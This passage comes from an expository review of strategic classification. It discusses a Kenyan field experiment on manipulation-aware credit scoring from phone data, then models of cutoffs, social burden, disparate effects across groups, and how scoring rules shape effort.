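Part of the benefit of secrecy came from people guessing the rule wrongly. Of the estimated changes in behaviour, 61% lowered people's payment when they couldn't see the rule, while 75% raised it when they could, although most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant. People who saw the rule for the income challenge made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts, but neither change was clearly different from zero.

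The experiment shows that anticipating manipulation helps, but it doesn't isolate the value of commitment. When the rules were disclosed, the anticipating rules had an average squared error about 21% lower than the standard ones. But the standard rules were naive, and a fixed-point rule might have achieved much of the same improvement. Björkegren and colleagues compared their rule with repeated retraining only in simulations, not in the field.

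### How much the model got right

The model predicted an average error of $4.02 for the disclosed anticipating rules, close to the actual $4.13. For the disclosed standard rules it predicted $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that the model is sometimes too pessimistic about standard rules. They suggest that the model works by avoiding rules that are very easy to manipulate, and that precise cost estimates may not be essential.

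Unequal gaming ability accounts for much of the correction. A version of the model in which everyone with the same recorded characteristics manipulated equally ranked the disclosed rules no better than a model that assumed no manipulation. This result is some of the most direct field evidence for muddling.

The size of the effect may depend on a small number of people. Under the standard income rule, somebody of average gaming ability would raise their payment by about 5 cents. If everyone manipulated by roughly that amount, the typical error would hardly change, but the model predicts that it would rise by 13 cents. Most of that increase must therefore come from people whose estimated gaming ability is far above average. The model is also most likely to be wrong about these people, because an unusually busy week can look like skilful manipulation.

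Björkegren and colleagues reduced the estimated spread of gaming ability to allow for such weeks, but they had to decide by how much. Before the complex challenges began, they chose an amount that made the anticipating rules noticeably different from the standard ones. They checked it against early results and kept it in every week but one.

The model also allows gaming ability to correlate with the characteristic being predicted only through self-reported technical skill, and treats all other differences in gaming ability as random. Yet Frankel and Kartik found that the value of commitment depends heavily on this correlation. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, manipulation lowered the standard rule's average squared error from 24.6 to 20.5 when people with higher target values found manipulation easier, but raised it to 80.1 when they found it harder. The anticipating rule did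 better in both cases, with errors of 10.4 and 29.5, but the evaluator in that simulation knew how hard manipulation was for each person when choosing the rule.

### Limits of the experiment

Phone use was a poor predictor in the first place. Ten measures of behaviour explained only 2.6% of the variation in income and 2.7% of the variation in whether somebody scored above the median on an intelligence test. Explaining 2.6% of the variation reduces the typical error by about 1.3%, compared with paying everyone the same amount. That reduction is about 5 cents in the income challenge, far less than the standard errors of around 20 cents. Björkegren and colleagues attribute the weak prediction to observing a small, fairly similar group of people for only a short time. A lender with years of repayment data might predict better and have more to lose from manipulation.

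The stakes were also low, with average payments under the disclosed rules of between $3 and $4 a week. The researchers compare this with a typical digital loan of $4.80, but borrowers have to repay a loan. Larger loans could justify methods that nobody would bother with for a few dollars, such as buying extra SIM cards, and one couldn't tell from the cost estimates how effective those methods were.

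Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, which fits the assumption of quadratic costs reasonably well. People seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards, although the researchers tested few penalties. This matters for the income challenge because both rules penalise people for sending texts.

Another simplification was to treat each behaviour separately. Paying people for missed incoming calls also led them to send more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to call. The estimator can in principle account for such links, but the researchers set them all to zero because their estimates of most were imprecise.

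Several changes to the original plan complicate the results. The researchers favoured targets for which the standard and anticipating rules differed enough, a criterion that was not in their registered plan. They say this tends to select targets that are more sensitive to manipulation. The average improvement may therefore be larger than it would be for targets chosen at random.

Most of the anticipating rules also used a slightly wrong distribution of gaming ability, and the researchers later found a better solution for the costs. Under their final model, half of the rules they had used achieved an estimated 90% or more of the possible improvement over the standard rule. These errors are more likely to have hidden some of the benefit than to have created it.

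Server problems prevented some people from uploading data in the first two weeks of the complex challenges, and the researchers had to discard another week. For each remaining week, they also left out anyone who didn't accept a challenge or upload data. People saw the details of a challenge only after accepting it, so they couldn't turn down the ones they disliked, though they could still fail to upload data.

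Some of the people in the final test had also helped supply the cost estimates. When the rules were disclosed, leaving out those who had previously been paid for the same behaviours made little difference. Without them, the typical errors were $4.68 for the standard rules and $4.11 for the anticipating ones.

### Cheaper ways to estimate costs

Few lenders could spend months paying people to change their behaviour, so Björkegren and colleagues tried asking people to predict the responses instead. They surveyed 13 experts and 158 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Typically, they told respondents how many texts somebody normally sends in a week and asked how many that person would send if paid two cents for each one.

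The answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs from the experiment. Respondents knew that texts were easier to manipulate than calls, but greatly underestimated the difference. Their answers implied that an extra call was about 1.4 times as costly as an extra text, while in the experiment it was about 14 times as costly. One respondent noticed a loophole in the questions about call length. If the reward per second exceeded the price of the call, two friends could put their phones down and leave the line open all day.

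Even these rough estimates were useful in one of two cases. The researchers used the model from the experiment to predict the typical error of several rules after disclosure. One alternative was an ordinary Lasso fitted after dropping the half of the behaviours that were easiest to manipulate.

| Rule | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.876 | 4.988 |
| Anticipating, costs from the survey | 3.644 | 4.989 |
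| Standard, without the cheaper half of behaviours | 3.602 | 4.991 |
| Anticipating, costs from the experiment | 3.591 | 4.975 |

For income, using the manipulation costs from the survey gave about four-fifths of the improvement gained by using those from the experiment, and dropping the behaviours that were easier to manipulate gave nearly all of it. For intelligence, neither shortcut helped. Dropping the right features still requires knowing which behaviours are easy to manipulate, and in this comparison that knowledge came from the experiment.

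A lender may also see each applicant only once, whereas the experiment followed people for many weeks. To imitate this, the researchers repeatedly re-estimated the costs using a single randomly chosen week for each person. The average of these estimates had a correlation of 0.9987 with the original ones, but averaging over many repetitions uses far more information than a lender would get from one visit per applicant. The estimated effect of technical skill varied too much between repetitions to be of much use.

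A lender that already uses a scoring rule has a harder problem, because it may never have seen its borrowers' natural actions. It can still learn about the costs of manipulation by randomly changing the weights for some borrowers, then estimate what everyone would have done without the rule. Björkegren and colleagues warn that these estimates depend more on the model being right than estimates based on directly observed natural actions.

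### What existing systems reveal

Researchers have also looked for manipulation in systems already in use. Björkegren and colleagues cite work on school exams in New York, pollution monitoring in China, fish vendors in Chile and census questions in Indonesia. The title of the Indonesian paper refers to a "(lack of) distortionary effects", so manipulation doesn't seem to have been a large problem there. In a 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania, the hope of getting larger digital loans was among the top five reasons people gave for keeping savings in mobile money accounts. This suggests that borrowers respond to what they think lenders reward. But saving more could also make them better able to repay, in which case it isn't pure manipulation.

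Evidence from a single rule can establish that people manipulate their data, but it may not be enough to choose a better rule. Suppose a lender gives a feature a weight of 0.5 and finds that the variance of borrowers' figures is 25% higher than before it used the feature. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the variance of x relative to that of natural actions is

1 + 2ρkβ + k²β²

Many combinations of k and ρ would produce a 25% rise at β = 0.5. Here are three, with the commitment weight for each and the variance the lender would see if it raised the weight to 1.

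| Correlation, ρ | k | Commitment weight | Relative variance at a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 1.59 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.59 | 2.00 |
| −0.5 | 2.41 | 0.30 | 4.41 |

The lender should raise the weight in the first two cases and lower it in the third, but the variance at a weight of 0.5 is the same in all three. The lender could tell the cases apart by trying a second weight, as long as borrowers' natural actions stayed the same. It could also distinguish them at a single weight if it later learned the borrowers' natural actions, because it could then see who had manipulated the most.

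Cutoffs raise the same difficulty. An unusually large number of scores just above a pass mark is a sign of manipulation, but it mainly shows what people near that mark were able to do. It is weaker evidence of how far others would go to reach a higher one. To choose a stricter cutoff, an evaluator needs to know the most that people will do to pass.

### Finding the best weight by trial

An evaluator can also look for the commitment rule without estimating costs, by trying slightly different rules and measuring the accuracy of each. Suppose the lender in the worked example starts at the fixed-point weight of 0.68. It announces a weight of 0.63 to a random half of its borrowers and 0.73 to the other half, waits for them to respond, and later learns their natural actions. The loss is 0.294 in the first group and 0.357 in the second, so a lower weight is better.

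The difference between the two losses gives the slope of the loss curve, about 0.62 per unit of weight. Without knowing k, the lender can repeat the test and lower the weight by a tenth of the slope each time, moving from 0.68 to 0.62, then 0.60, then 0.59, the commitment weight.

The lender must give borrowers enough time to respond. If it measured accuracy while they were still behaving as they had under the old weight, the losses would be 0.322 and 0.321. The lender would conclude that 0.68 was already about right and stay at the fixed point, as it would if it retrained. Borrowers must also know which group they are in, so that they respond to the weight that applies to them.

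Small changes in the weights produce small differences in accuracy, which are hard to detect. In Kenya, it took about 2,500 weekly observations to establish a 51-cent difference between the disclosed rules. With the same random variation, a difference one-tenth as large would require about 100 times as many observations, or 250,000. A large online lender might have that many customers, but a college wouldn't have that many applicants.

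Trial and error also gets harder as the number of features grows. A lender that uses 20 features has to learn how the loss changes with each of the 20 weights, and learn it again once the weights have moved. A cost model avoids this because it can predict the response to any combination of weights. Björkegren and colleagues estimated costs for 64 behaviours and could then use a computer to compare every possible rule with up to three features. But trial and error doesn't depend on the model's assumptions, and it picks up the correlation between gaming ability and natural actions, which their model mostly leaves out.

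A decision-maker who adjusts a rule gradually can also end up with the wrong one, as in the earlier example of a college stuck with a negative weight on test scores. A rough estimate of how hard it is for applicants to manipulate their scores would help such a college choose a better starting rule.

Another problem is that a trial on a small group would measure the wrong response when applicants compete for a fixed number of places. If a college tells only a few applicants that it will put more weight on test scores, they may prepare more and win places from others. If it tells everyone, they may all prepare more, and the score needed for admission rises. The college could instead change the weight for all applicants in some years and not in others, but it would get only one observation a year.

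## Whose losses the rule should count

A lender can find the most accurate rule by trial and error, but accuracy measures only the lender's losses. The people it judges spend effort on manipulation, which some find harder than others. That effort can also be useful, since a student who prepares for a test may learn something. The best rule depends on which of these effects the evaluator counts.

### Counting wasted effort

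Suppose a college uses an admissions test to decide how large a scholarship to offer each student. Natural scores have a standard deviation of 1. Half the students have a gaming ability of 0 and half have 2, regardless of their natural scores. With m = 1, the most accurate linear rule has a weight of 0.59, as in the earlier example.

At a weight of β, students with a gaming ability of 2 raise their scores by 2β at a cost of β², so the average cost is β²/2. Students as a group gain nothing from this, because the college adjusts the constant to keep the average scholarship the same. If the college counts a unit of this cost as much as a unit of squared error, it minimises

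(1 − β)² + β⁴ + β²/2

and the best weight falls to 0.5. The average squared error rises from 0.289 to 0.313, while the average cost to students falls from 0.174 to 0.125.

Wasted effort is a reason to flatten the rule even without muddling. If every student had a gaming ability of 1, the college could adjust the rule's constant to offset the gaming, keep a weight of 1 and make no errors. If it also counted the students' effort as a loss, it would lower the weight to 0.67.

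Raising a cutoff has the opposite effect on effort. The lender in the earlier example wants applicants with a natural rating of at least 6, and everyone will raise their rating by up to one unit to pass. The table gives the social burden, which is the average amount by which qualified applicants have to raise their rating to pass.

| Cutoff | Wrong decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 0 |
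| 6.5 | 5% | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0% | 0.125 |

The first half-unit removes half of the errors and imposes a quarter of the burden. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* proves that accuracy and burden conflict in general when the cost of changing a record depends only on how likely people with the old and new records are to be qualified. Any rule then works like a cutoff on that likelihood. Every cutoff that is more accurate than the best one for honest applicants is also higher and imposes a larger burden.

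Commitment increases the burden here. At a cutoff of 6.5, everyone between 5.5 and 6.5 shows 6.5. Half of them are qualified, so the lender has no reason to reject them. For similar reasons, every cutoff from 6.5 to 7 is a fixed-point rule, and a lender that can commit chooses 7, the most burdensome of these. In the scholarship example, by contrast, commitment reduces the average cost to students from 0.23 to 0.17.

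The paper recommends a cutoff between the two extremes in some cases. After a disaster, for instance, an aid agency can't afford to help everyone who games its rule, but people in real need may find it very hard to change their records. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) lets the evaluator control this trade-off by adding a penalty for social harm when training the classifier.

### Unequal burdens

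A higher cutoff can also widen the gap in burden between groups. If two groups have the same natural ratings but one finds each unit twice as hard to add, its burden is twice the other's at any cutoff. Moving the cutoff from 6.5 to 7 quadruples both burdens and therefore the gap.

The gap can grow even when raising a score is equally hard for everyone. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A larger share of them would therefore have to raise their scores to reach a given cutoff. The study assumed how hard it is to gain each point rather than measuring it, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

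Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, studied who suffers from a rule's errors. Suppose a college must use one cutoff for two groups, and students in both are qualified if their natural score is at least 6. Students in group A will raise their scores by up to 1 point to get in, but students in group B can't afford as much coaching and will raise theirs by at most half a point. A cutoff of 7 would admit exactly the qualified students in group A, and a cutoff of 6.5 would do the same for group B. At 6.75, the college admits unqualified students from group A with natural scores between 5.75 and 6, and rejects qualified students from group B with natural scores between 6 and 6.25.

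Hu and colleagues prove that a reasonable cutoff can err only in these directions. If the groups in this example are equally large and scores are evenly spread, all cutoffs from 6.5 to 7 produce the same number of errors. If the college judges cutoffs only by accuracy, it then has no reason to prefer wrongly admitting students from group A to wrongly rejecting students from group B.

Paying part of group B's costs as a remedy can leave both groups worse off. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, scores run from 0 to 1. Students in group A are qualified at 0.4 or above and those in group B at 0.3 or above, because the test understates group B's ability. Without a subsidy, the best cutoff is about 0.40, which classifies everyone in group B correctly but admits some unqualified students from group A.

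If the college can offer a subsidy, only the college gains. It chooses to pay 44% of group B's costs and raises the cutoff to about 0.55. Group A loses its undeserved places, and the college rejects qualified students from group B with natural scores between 0.30 and 0.35. Students who still get in also pay more. For a student in group B with a natural score of 0.35, the cost of reaching the cutoff, net of the subsidy, rises from 0.47 to 0.99, where admission is worth 1.

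The subsidy backfires because it makes a stricter cutoff less damaging to the college's accuracy. Hu and colleagues note that a college can prevent this by judging students as it did before the subsidy. The effect also depends on what the subsidy pays for. In *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025), subsidies lower the cost of genuine improvement, or recourse, but not of manipulation. If what the decision-maker reveals to applicants stays fixed, larger subsidies shrink the gap in costs between groups towards zero. They also benefit the decision-maker under some conditions on costs.

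### When preparation is learning

So far, preparation has raised scores without raising skill. Now suppose that a share λ of each point gained through preparation is real learning. The college wants to match the scholarship to a student's skill after preparation, which is η + λβγ. With the constant set to be right on average, the average squared error in the scholarship example becomes

(1 − β)² + β²(β − λ)²

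The table gives the best weight for three values of λ. The second column of weights adds the students' costs, as before. The third also adds the benefit of new skill, assuming each unit is worth 2.

| Share that is learning, λ | Accuracy only | Accuracy and effort | Accuracy, effort and new skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.16 |

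The case for flattening weakens as preparation becomes more useful. When half of preparation is learning, the fixed-point weight is 0.80 and the most accurate weight is 0.78. When all of it is learning, the score equals the student's skill, so both weights are 1. A college that values new skill highly sets a higher weight, 1.16. This exaggerates the differences between students, but the larger rewards lead them to study more.

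A college may not know which row of the table applies to it. Even with data from all over Brazil, Reyes and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the preparation was learning.

### Rewarding the right kind of effort

An evaluator who uses several measures can also influence how people prepare. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a student with a fixed amount of time, whose grade depends on a test and homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework.

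If the teacher dropped homework from the grade because students can copy it, the student would cheat on the test. If the test and homework count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying is the best choice for any weight on homework between one-third and two-thirds.

Now suppose an hour of study adds only 1 point to each score. The student can replace that hour with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same scores and have 20 minutes left over. No grading rule that rewards higher scores can then get the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that substitutions of this kind are the only obstacle. Whenever a rule that rewards higher scores can induce a particular mix of effort, some weighted sum of the scores can too.

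This result is about the balance between measures. Doubling both weights doesn't change how the student divides their time, because they have a fixed number of hours to spend. In the scholarship example, however, students decide how much to prepare, so the overall steepness of the rule matters.

Weighted sums are no longer always enough when students differ. *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (Alon, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which studying adds 4 points to every student's homework and test scores. Some students can instead add 9 points to their homework score by cheating, and others can add 9 points to their test score. Any weighted sum leads at least one group to cheat. Basing the grade on the lower of the two scores leads both groups to study, because cheating leaves one score at zero.

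Harris, Heidari and Wu (2021) found in *Stateful Strategic Regression* that repeated assessment lets a decision-maker reward more kinds of effort, because knowledge carries over from one test to the next and cheating doesn't. In the version where study adds only 1 point to each score, an hour of cheating adds 1.5 points to one term's grade. If everything learned carries over, an hour of study in the first of two terms adds 1 point to each term's grade, or 2 in total. The student therefore studies in the first term, but still not in the last.

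In these models, people know how their effort will affect the result. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to yes-or-no decisions and to people who may not fully understand the rule or how one feature affects another.

### Random weights

An evaluator may want agents to balance their effort across two tasks, when some agents find one task easier and the rest find the other easier. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, show that fixed, published weights do badly when only the agent knows which task is easier. Even offering a choice of linear schemes can't get both types of agent to work on both tasks.

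The evaluator can instead announce two sets of weights and choose between them at random after the work is done. A college might say that either the test or coursework will count for 70%, with equal probability. Students who dislike risk then work on both, while those who don't mind it treat the two as equally weighted and still concentrate on the easier one.

The disadvantage of random weights is that they expose agents to risk, so an employer would have to pay higher wages. Ederer and colleagues find that random weights are worse than published ones if the evaluator already knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough, or if balanced effort isn't valuable enough. Random weights are better when, for example, agents only slightly prefer one task, or when agents are very risk-averse and the measures contain little noise.

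### Ignoring data to preserve incentives

Accurate data that nobody can manipulate may also be worth ignoring. *Data and incentives* (Liang and Madsen, 2024) extends Holmström's model of career concerns, in which people work harder to seem talented. It distinguishes data about lasting quality, such as a worker's creativity, from data about temporary circumstances, such as an illness.

Suppose talent and luck are normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. An extra unit of output raises an employer's estimate of talent by 0.5. If new data explain half of the variance in talent, the employer relies less on output, and the figure falls to 0.33. If the data explain half of the variance in luck, output becomes a better guide to talent, and the figure rises to 0.67. People's reward for effort changes in the same proportion. A college that uses more data on lasting ability could therefore weaken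 students' incentive to study for the test.

Whether a regulator should ban such data depends on whether people work too little or too much. If they overwork because they care about their reputations, data about lasting quality can help by reducing that pressure.

New data can also affect people very unevenly. In one of Liang and Madsen's examples, employers begin to measure how often workers move house. The 5% who move most often vary much more in reliability, so employers attend more closely to their output. As a result, these workers' effort rises fivefold, while everyone else's falls by about half. Total welfare falls no matter how much workers care about their reputations.

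Liang and Madsen (2020) point out in *Data and Incentives*, an earlier version of the paper, that an evaluator who wants both effort and accurate forecasts faces a trade-off when people differ in how well they can manipulate the data.

### The case for counting only accuracy

Frankel and Kartik leave out both the cost of manipulation and any useful effort. They defend their model as deliberately simple, meant to make one qualitative point clear rather than to capture the details of any application. Because their evaluator cares only about accuracy, any benefit from flattening must come from better information. This would be harder to see if the evaluator had several aims, because counting the cost of manipulation lowers the best weight even when manipulation destroys no information.

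Accuracy is also easier to measure. A college can compare its predictions with how students later perform, but it can't learn from those results how much weight to give students' effort or what a unit of new skill is worth. The values of 1 and 2 in the table are assumptions, and other values would lead to other rules.

This is a good reason to study accuracy separately, but a weak reason for a college to consider only accuracy when it chooses a rule. In the scholarship example, commitment changes the weight only from 0.68 to 0.59, while the appropriate weight ranges from 0.50 to 1.16 depending on the aim and the kind of preparation. A college that counts only accuracy also makes a value judgement, because it treats students' wasted effort and new skill as worth nothing in themselves.
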